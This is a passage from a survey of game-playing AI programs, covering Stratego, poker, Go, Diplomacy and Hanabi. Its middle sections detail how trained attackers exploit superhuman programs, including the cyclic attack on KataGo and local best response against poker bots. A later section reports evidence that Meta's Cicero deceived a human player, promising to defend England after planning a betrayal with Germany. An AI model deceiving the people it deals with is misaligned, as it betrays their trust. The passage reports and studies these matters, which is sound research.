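Their own program, Ataraxos, also learned Stratego through self-play, and it adds an explicit prediction of the opponent's hidden pieces. After the main training, Sokota and colleagues trained a second network, the belief network, on games Ataraxos played against itself. At each position, this network receives what one player can see and learns to predict the types of the other player's hidden pieces, which the game records include. It predicts the pieces one at a time, each depending on the ones before, so it can produce complete, plausible arrangements without listing all 10^33 possibilities.

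Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for 40 moves, using its own policy for both sides. It averages the estimated results, shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities. In the matches against people, this took a little over a second per move.

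In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks and told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and reuse any he found. This makes the match a better test than those of AlphaStar or Pluribus, although one person can try only some of the possible strategies in 20 games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

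Sokota and colleagues measured how much the belief network contributes by replacing it with probabilities calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Search with the random-play belief | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| Search with the learned belief | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |

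Using the learned belief instead of the cruder one added about 70 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 60 percent of games. The two intervals overlap slightly, but if the measurements are independent, the difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Search with the cruder belief still produced over two fifths of the improvement. This is the clearest test in any of these programs of whether play depends on a representation of hidden facts, but it was possible only because the belief is in a separate network that the designers could replace.

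The policy was very strong even without search. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the belief network was not ready when the matches began, so the policy played alone. It won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat 26–21 with 3 draws. With search, Ataraxos later beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he knew its style by then.

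A policy without a belief network may still contain assumptions about hidden pieces. When Sokota and colleagues trained the policy on random starting arrangements instead of learned ones, it became much weaker. They attribute this partly to the weak arrangements and partly to bad assumptions the policy had learned about its opponents' pieces. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

The belief network has the same limitation as the ranges in Pluribus. It learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it predicts what an opponent who played like Ataraxos would be hiding, and it did not adjust to Niemeijer's habits.

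One of Ataraxos's inputs comes close to a belief about a belief. For each of its own pieces, the policy receives the probability that the opponent would assign to every type, assuming random arrangements and moves. This represents what another player could conclude, but the formula is fixed and gives the same answer whether or not the opponent is paying attention. Human players reported that the program's pieces were unusually hard to read and that it seemed to get its opponents to make moves that helped it. Dong Kim had a similar impression of Libratus, but neither program had any information about the person it was playing.

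*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also suggests that programs don't need an explicit belief model to play real-time games well. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information, much simpler than StarCraft II. The paper's program learned the game through plain self-play, with wins and losses as the only reward, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

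### Probes of card-playing networks

Researchers have recently begun to look for hidden-card information in networks that nobody designed to track it. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian Rummy, in which two players draw and discard until one can arrange all 13 cards into sets and sequences. He then trained linear probes, decoders that can only add up weighted signals, and these recovered information about the opponent's hand.

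A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so this is better evidence than success with a more complicated decoder. But some of the information is easy to get, because everyone sees which cards a player takes from the face-up pile, and the network's input lists the ones the opponent has taken. Mohan's network won 53.9 percent of its games against the strongest existing program, which explicitly tracks its opponent's draws and discards. That is suggestive, but the network began its training by imitating that program, so it may have learned some of the tracking from it.

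Kamel and colleagues trained a small language model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player hold'em poker, written out as text. One decoder identified a player's type of hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98 percent accuracy, while a linear decoder reached about 80 percent. Another decoder's estimates of the player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the correct values, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

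These results provide little evidence about how the programs represent their opponents, because a hand's type depends only on the player's own cards and the shared ones, and much of its chance of winning depends on them too. Kamel and colleagues write that a network trained on poker records should learn a range of possible hidden hands, and that editing this range should change the network's predictions, but they report no such edits.

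Their data would also have let them test a more interesting question, whether the network had learned an opponent model in the ordinary sense. Each simulated player had its own randomly chosen style, including how often it bluffed, and a network that predicts the next action well might learn to recognize that style from earlier bets. Kamel and colleagues did not look for this in poker, but they mention that Adam Karvonen found something similar in chess, where a language model trained on games had learned to estimate the players' skill.

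### What each program has

| Program | Probabilities for hidden facts | Model of a particular opponent | Model of a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Yes, calculated during play | Almost none | No |
| Pluribus | Yes, calculated during play | No | No |
| AlphaStar | Possible, untested | None kept between matches, untested within one | Untested |
| OpenAI Five | Possible, and its memory does predict enemy attacks | None kept between games, untested within one | Untested |
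| DeepNash | No explicit ones, otherwise untested | None kept between games, untested within one | Untested |
| Ataraxos | Yes, learned from self-play | None kept between games | Only a formula for what an opponent could infer |

The "no" for Pluribus in the last column is a judgement call. Pluribus calculates how its betting looks to an observer, which is a kind of belief, but the observer is imaginary and the same at every table. Someone who counts this as a model of a mind should probably also count Ataraxos's formula.

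The "untested" entries matter most for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, because both have a memory that lasts for a whole match. This memory could record that an opponent attacks early or keeps returning to the top lane, and training would reward that if it helped the program win. AlphaStar's league contained opponents with very different styles, so this ability would probably have been more useful to it than to OpenAI Five, whose training opponents were always versions of itself. A simple first test would be to train a decoder to identify from AlphaStar's memory which league member it was facing, but nobody appears to have published one.

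Some of these gaps may be permanent. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, they were told that the program's code no longer works. The code for Ataraxos's Stratego program is public, so outside researchers could decode and edit its policy network as Li and colleagues did with Othello.

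## Weaknesses found by trained attackers

Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99 percent of the time but always loses to one odd opening, which one opponent in 500 tries. Over 10,000 games it faces the opening about 20 times and still wins about 98.8 percent overall. The weakness barely changes its record, but anyone who knows the opening can win every game. Exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent, so a win rate averaged over the opponents who happened to play does not measure it.

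*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap in Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game. A near-perfect equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips a hand from a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The best possible opponent would have won an average of 2.39 chips a hand, slightly more than it could have won from a player acting at random.

Researchers can calculate the best reply exactly in Leduc, but not in full no-limit hold'em or StarCraft II. In those two games, they build an attacker and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger attacker might win more.

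### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker for two-player no-limit hold'em, called local best response. It can look up the target program's strategy but not its cards, and it works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the target could hold.
2. After each of the target's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the target takes that action with that hand, then rescales. Pluribus has to assume a strategy for its opponents in this calculation. Local best response uses the target's real strategy, so its range is exact.
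3. For each action it could take, it calculates its average winnings if nobody bets again afterwards. For a bet, it includes the chance that the target folds.
4. It takes the most profitable action, or folds if every other action would lose money.

Suppose the pot holds 100 and the attacker has a 40 percent chance of winning if both players check to the end. Checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the attacker bets 100, the target folds 60 percent of the time, and the attacker beats the remaining hands only 25 percent of the time. The bet is worth

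0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50,

so the attacker bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All four used strategies computed in advance for a simplified version of the game. They also tested a program that treated every hand separately but included only pot-sized and all-in bets. Moravčík and colleagues ran the same tests on DeepStack, which re-solves the game at every decision.

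| Attacker's winnings in mbb/game | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every hand separate | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

In its worst test, each of the four competition programs lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/game. This weakness did not show in the competition, where less than 24 mbb/game separated the top three programs in their matches against each other.

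Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because Brown and Sandholm had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

Most of the competition programs' losses came from grouping hands together. The attacker still won 4,789 mbb/game against Hyperborean 2014 when it used only bet sizes the program already covered, so that the program never had to round a bet. Keeping every hand separate removed that problem but left room for very few bet sizes, and the attacker won heavily by betting other amounts.

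DeepStack's results are good evidence that re-solving during play removes large weaknesses. They do not show that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, because local best response can miss weaknesses. Local best response lost 536 mbb/game to the program with separate hands when both sides used that program's bet sizes, although a full best response would have won 90 mbb/game. Local best response also tends to bet too early. Against a player who always calls, it won 34 of a possible 50 big blinds a hand when it could bet in any round, and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds.

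Nobody appears to have published such a test of Libratus or Pluribus. Outsiders cannot run one from the published hands, because the attacker needs to know how the program would have played every other hand it could have held.

### Training an attacker against a frozen program

A more general method is to freeze the target, so that it stops learning, and train a second program against it by trial and error. The frozen target keeps making the same mistake, so the attacker can specialize in exploiting it, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides keep learning and a trick that works at first may later fail.

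Timbers and colleagues combined this training with search. Their attacker uses the target's policy to predict the target's moves and calculate which hidden cards it is likely to hold. In Leduc, the attacker found 93 percent of the trained program's true exploitability. In a version of hold'em with only four possible actions, it won 99 percent of the maximum possible against a random player, compared with 65 percent for local best response. But against a player who always calls, it won only 69 percent of the maximum, compared with 99 percent for local best response.

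A learned attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's strength. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a version trained for 50,000 steps but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. They believe the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from.

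*Adversarial Policies* (2019) had already described attackers that beat simulated robots trained through self-play. The attackers won by confusing the robots, without being generally good at the games. One defence protected against this confusion, but a new attacker then learned to trip the robots.

*Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker with the training method behind DeepNash. A separate attacker trained against Solly for each position at the table. The attackers won about 1 unit a round from a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from much later versions. Longer training evidently made Solly harder to exploit, though stronger attackers might have won more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained with an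 opponent.

The evidence from StarCraft II is weaker. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) measures a program's robustness by its result against the hardest opponent in a fixed set, so it misses any attack that none of those opponents uses. AlphaStar's own exploiters were restarted during training and might have been stronger attackers otherwise. In the league that *TStarBot-X* describes, exploiters that kept training without restarting stayed competitive with the main agent.

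Outside researchers have mostly attacked programs in small StarCraft II battles, without bases or long-term plans. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence called PATROL in this setting. PATROL worked with one attacker and one defender when the defender had prior knowledge of the attacker, but failed after the researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) points out that most earlier work also let the attacker observe everything, which the fog of war prevents in a normal StarCraft game.

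Some attacks do things that no opponent could do. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes legal actions, such as calling, from programs playing small forms of poker. This was 2.2 times as effective as removing actions at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. This shows that the programs depend heavily on a few important choices.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

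The best-documented attack on a strong game program comes from Go, which has no hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans.

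Researchers trained an attacker against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the network's parameters. When searching ahead, it used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions that searched more.

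The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, a player gets no points for territory that contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory and got it to pass too early. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. The attack by Timbers and colleagues on their Go-playing copy of AlphaZero had exploited a similar flaw.

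Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could not change the result. The passing attack lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. They trained a new attacker against it, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training, and this one found a weakness in the play itself. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack worked just as well without the passing rule:

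| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they show that search alone was not a practical defence. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped just one move before it lost the ring.

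The attacker was a poor Go player. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings that place every player on one scale cannot represent this cycle.

People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose against anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

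The computer attacker transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its new opponent's, while Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it.

### Defences and what broke them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original attacker with just 32 visits. But after more training against the new versions, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

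In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these two, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type might learn a local method for judging whether a group was safe, which would fail on large groups.

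| Defence | Attack that beat it | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
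| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 percent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo also needed fairly little computation to learn to beat any particular attacker. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. But the final attacker still used only 26 percent as much computation as the program it attacked, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent.

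The vision transformer's losses suggest that the network type was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play was, since two copies that misjudge large rings in the same way will rarely exploit the error. They do not rule out that a much larger transformer or another design would solve the problem. But adding examples to KataGo's training did not give it the general understanding that a beginner can get from a short explanation.

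### Simplified games and missing situations

The poker programs' losses to local best response and KataGo's losses to the ring have different causes. Slumbot's simplified game groups hands together, so more training within it could not have enabled the program to distinguish them. Solving the actual situation during play removes much of this error.

KataGo's network received the exact position of every stone, but it had not learned in training to evaluate certain rings of stones correctly. Searching further helped only partly, because the search used the same network to evaluate the positions it reached. OpenAI Five's trouble with split-pushing probably had a similar cause, although Dota 2 also hides information from players.

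A poker program that uses a neural network could also have this problem. Moravčík and colleagues reduced the risk by training DeepStack's networks on randomly generated ranges, including ones that good players would rarely have. Random training situations are much harder to design for StarCraft or Dota 2, where an unusual strategy may take many minutes to carry out.

Wang and colleagues suggest that regret minimization or a league like AlphaStar's might be more robust than KataGo's self-play, but they did not test either. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still studying it, much as Libratus did overnight.

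Nobody can now determine how well the programs of 2017 to 2019 would have resisted such attacks. Their developers did not give outsiders copies to train against, and a few days of public games cannot replace the thousands of processor-days of computation used for the cyclic attack. The results of Rerun, the retrained copy of OpenAI Five, give a minimum for OpenAI Five's exploitability, but the exact figure is unknown for all four programs. Researchers could attack an open-source relative such as TStarBot-X, but they could not check whether the same attack worked on AlphaStar.

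A better test would combine machine attackers with human ones. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) used both on a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, training an attacker and having experts play repeatedly against six copies of the program. Human play alone can miss a lot. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before the cyclic attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness in that time.

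## Diplomacy, Hanabi and mixed teams: when a program must predict people

In games where players gain by cooperating, a program that is very hard to exploit can still do badly because it may fail to coordinate with its partners.

### A game with two good answers

Two allies, A and B, must each send an army north or south at the same moment, without talking. The attack works only if both armies go the same way. Each cell gives what A and B earn.

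| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both go north, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both going south is also an equilibrium, although the outcome is worse for them.

Suppose a program in A's position trains with copies of itself and learns to go north. With a copy it scores 3 every time, the most the game offers. Then it plays with people, who go south 80 percent of the time, perhaps only because earlier players did. The program now scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, while going south would average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. More self-play cannot correct this, because nothing in the training games depends on what people do.

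Playing safe only partly solves the problem. If A goes north 40 percent of the time, A earns 1.2 on average whatever B does, which is the minimax guarantee for this game. In the bluffing game, a good opponent could hold A to the guaranteed amount, so A lost nothing by settling for it. Here B has no reason to do that, and A earns 0.4 less than it could by predicting B. The prediction can be crude, because A only needs to know whether people go north more or less than 40 percent of the time, which a tally of past games would show.

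### Diplomacy without talking

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these centres wins. All players write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, stay put or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks usually need support, so players spend the time between turns making private agreements, which nobody has to keep.

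Researchers first worked on no-press Diplomacy, a version without talking. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3 percent.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, describe DORA, a program that learned entirely through self-play, without human games. They began with a popular two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax theorem applies. DORA averaged 78 percent over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck, even though the humans could practise against it first. (It was still far from unbeatable. A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 86 percent of games against its most robust version.)

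In seven-player Diplomacy, researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot, the program from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
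| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among the human-like programs, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. The last two rows are the most informative, because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each had apparently learned its own way of cooperating. In Diplomacy, a supporting order has to match the supported move exactly, so two players who want to help each other can still fail, as A and B do above. Pluribus largely avoided this problem, since poker players have few chances to cooperate.

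### Planning that stays close to human play

The remedy begins with a network that predicts people's moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained one on more than 150,000 human games. But a program that only imitates people also imitates their mistakes. In 2022 Jacob and colleagues introduced a method called piKL, which lets a program look for better moves while penalizing it for straying from the imitation policy. Each player is assumed to maximize

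average reward − λ × sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)),

where π is the player's policy and τ is the imitation policy. The sum is zero when the two are the same and grows as they move apart. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is what the action earns on average. A large λ keeps the player close to human habits, and a small one lets the reward decide.

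In the game with two allies, τ is 0.2 for north and 0.8 for south. With a partner who follows τ, going north earns 0.6 on average and going south earns 1.6. A player with λ = 10 then goes north 18 percent of the time, almost as often as a person would, while a player with λ = 1 does so 8 percent of the time. If both allies plan with λ = 1, the only stable outcome is for each to go north about 4 percent of the time. If both use λ = 0.1, going north nearly every time is also stable, so self-play could again settle on a habit that people don't share.

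AlphaStar's training also penalized departures from the imitation policy, mainly to help the program explore. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty to predict people. Its program, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of λ values, some high, but plays with a very low λ itself. It therefore expects fairly humanlike moves from others and picks something close to the best reply.

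The tournament consisted of 200 Diplomacy games, each between one program and six people from a pool of 62. The players knew that one of the seven was a program, but not which one. Four programs played 50 games each.

| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4% | 6 |
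| DORA | 13% | 3% | 32 |

Training kept one version of Diplodocus closer to human play than the other. BRBot learned the best reply to the imitation network, which makes bad blunders more often than people do. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament was too small to show a difference between BRBot and Diplodocus, or to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. In games among programs, however, both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28 percent and BRBot scored 18, with standard errors of about 1 point. In games with people, DORA scored about average, a poor result for a program whose method had beaten top players in the two-player game.

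### Cicero: adding conversation

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game, with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that it combines a planner like the one in Diplodocus with a language model, a network that writes text. They trained the language model on text from the internet and then on the messages from about 40,000 human games. During a turn, Cicero works as follows:

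1. An imitation network predicts each player's moves from the board, the recent moves and that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions with the formula above, so that players are expected to act like people but to lean towards moves that benefit them.
3. Cicero chooses the move that does best against the predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
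4. For each message, it also selects a move it would like the recipient to make, from those the recipient seems likely to accept. The language model then writes a message to fit both planned moves, which the developers call intents.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would probably leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero plays France and asks England to call off their fight. If England agrees, Cicero puts the probability that the English fleet will withdraw at 85 percent and pulls back its own. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the probability of an attack at about 90 percent and keeps its armies on the coast.

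Cicero gives a promise more weight when people who write such messages usually keep their word and when this player would gain by keeping it. It has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. It predicts each player's moves using only that player's own conversation with Cicero. If Cicero and Germany are planning to attack England, the prediction for England therefore does not depend on England knowing about the plan.

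Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Turns allowed only five minutes for negotiation, which probably helped hide its occasional nonsensical messages.

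It is less clear that Cicero won by negotiating. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and a copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. It also held more supply centres than people did with every one of the seven powers.

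They recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation, so they could see when a suggestion changed someone's mind. People followed 21.1 percent of other people's suggestions and 10.9 percent of Cicero's. In a further 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of message gained 0.2 supply centres over messages picked at random, and the true effect could easily be zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Messages may matter more with people than with other copies of Cicero, but these results suggest that most of its strength came from planning moves.

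### Was Cicero honest?

The Cicero paper describes the program as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI promoted its "use of honesty". Peter Park, an MIT researcher, thought the paper's description sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", according to Missoula Current. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue that Cicero had learned to deceive.

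The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* quotes an example from Park and colleagues. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had said that the program's messages matched its plans at the time, but that its plans sometimes changed. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the example, because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the betrayal with Germany.

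Lewis's explanation is still technically possible, since Cicero recalculates its plan after every message and could have switched twice. But it wouldn't settle whether Cicero deceived England. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. That definition doesn't require a fixed intention to betray, and England ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero either way.

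Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to look for promised moves that the sender did not make. It flagged 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. The comparison is rough because about half of the flagged cases were false alarms and the program missed vaguer promises, such as alliances. It supports "largely honest" in the narrow sense that Cicero usually made the moves it announced. People still marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

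### Hanabi: private conventions

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game, so nobody has any reason to lie. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must build five shared stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players learn about their own cards from hints, such as which of them are blue.

Programs trained through self-play quickly give hints extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This works very well when both partners come from the same training run, but it can fail with a partner from another run, where "blue" might mean something else.

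*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a leading self-play program averaged 23.99 points with itself but 20.99 with versions that differed only in their random seed. These figures are for the copy that did best with such partners. The paper's method, other-play, prevents programs from assigning special meanings to things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the colours blue and red. Other arbitrary conventions can still form, because not all of them rely on interchangeable things, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning*.

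Hu and colleagues' own method, off-belief learning, changes how a program interprets its partner's past moves. It values each action as

the average final score if everyone follows the new policy from now on, with the hidden cards drawn as if an older policy had made all the moves so far.

If the older policy is completely random, a hint that a card is green shows only that the card is green, because a random player would have been equally likely to give that hint whatever else was true. The program still learns to give useful hints because it assumes its partner will act sensibly on them later. If it assumed that its partner's future play would also be random, it would gain nothing by hinting.

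With no conventions, off-belief learning scored 20.92. Repeating the process restores some inferences. At the second level, the program interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner has seen a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given starting policy and setting for randomness, the method has only one possible result, so separate training runs should reach the same one. In their tests, it did better than earlier methods when paired with independently trained partners or with a program that imitated people, especially at levels above the first.

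These partners were all programs, even the one trained on human games. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) broadened the test but still used only programs, pairing each of its Hanabi programs with 40 others that were not designed to work with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that self-play programs do badly with people. The study used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks must keep out of each other's way in a cramped kitchen. Later researchers have trained programs without human data to play alongside people, but Bakhtin and colleagues note that such methods have succeeded only in simplified settings and have not matched people in large cooperative games.

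### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five is at least a partial counterexample. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but in 2019 OpenAI let people take over some of the heroes. OpenAI had considered a mixed match a year earlier but assumed the program would need special training, and was surprised by how well it managed without any. Testers said they felt supported by it. Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator, said it sacrificed its hero for hers and seemed to trust that she knew what she was doing. She added, "I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates."

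People played 35,466 cooperative games during the Arena, nearly five times the number of competitive games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). But the 99.4 percent win rate covers only competitive games, and OpenAI published no comparable result for mixed teams. Even a high win rate would have been hard to interpret, because four very strong heroes could win with a teammate who contributed nothing. A better test would replace one copy of the program with a person of known skill, then compare the team's loss in strength with the loss when the same person joins four people as good as the program.

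The impressions are still evidence that self-play doesn't always produce a useless partner. Cooperation is probably easier in Dota 2 than in Hanabi or Diplomacy, because teammates can see each other and helping someone in a fight is useful whatever conventions they follow. A hero that arrives a second late may still help, while a Diplomacy order that supports the wrong province does nothing. Training with random teams of heroes may also have made the program less dependent on what its teammates did.

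### Predicting moves and modelling minds

The programs that worked best with people in Diplomacy all relied on statistics about human moves. Diplodocus adds only the assumption that players want to do well. It predicts what a typical person would do on a given board but does not model why people have those habits.

Cicero comes closer to modelling a mind. Bakhtin and colleagues write that it infers players' "beliefs and intentions", though an intention here is just a set of planned moves. For beliefs, the developers limited the information each prediction could use. Cicero predicts England's moves from England's own conversation, so it can predict that England will leave a province undefended because it doesn't know about an agreed attack. This accounts for what a player has been told, but not for what the player concludes from it.

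*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a program that hides information without an explicit model of its opponents. That seems wrong, since one of Cicero's filters predicts how every player would respond to a draft message and blocks the message if their responses would hurt Cicero. But it predicts moves only for the current turn. Cicero does not represent how much a player trusts it, or how a broken promise might affect the rest of the game.

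In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew that Cicero was taking part and got better at recognizing it as each game went on. Of all the messages they sent, 3.7 percent were admitted lies to Cicero and 0.6 percent were admitted lies to other people. They sent Cicero somewhat more than twice as many messages as they sent other people, which explains only part of the difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

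## Whether these games required general intelligence

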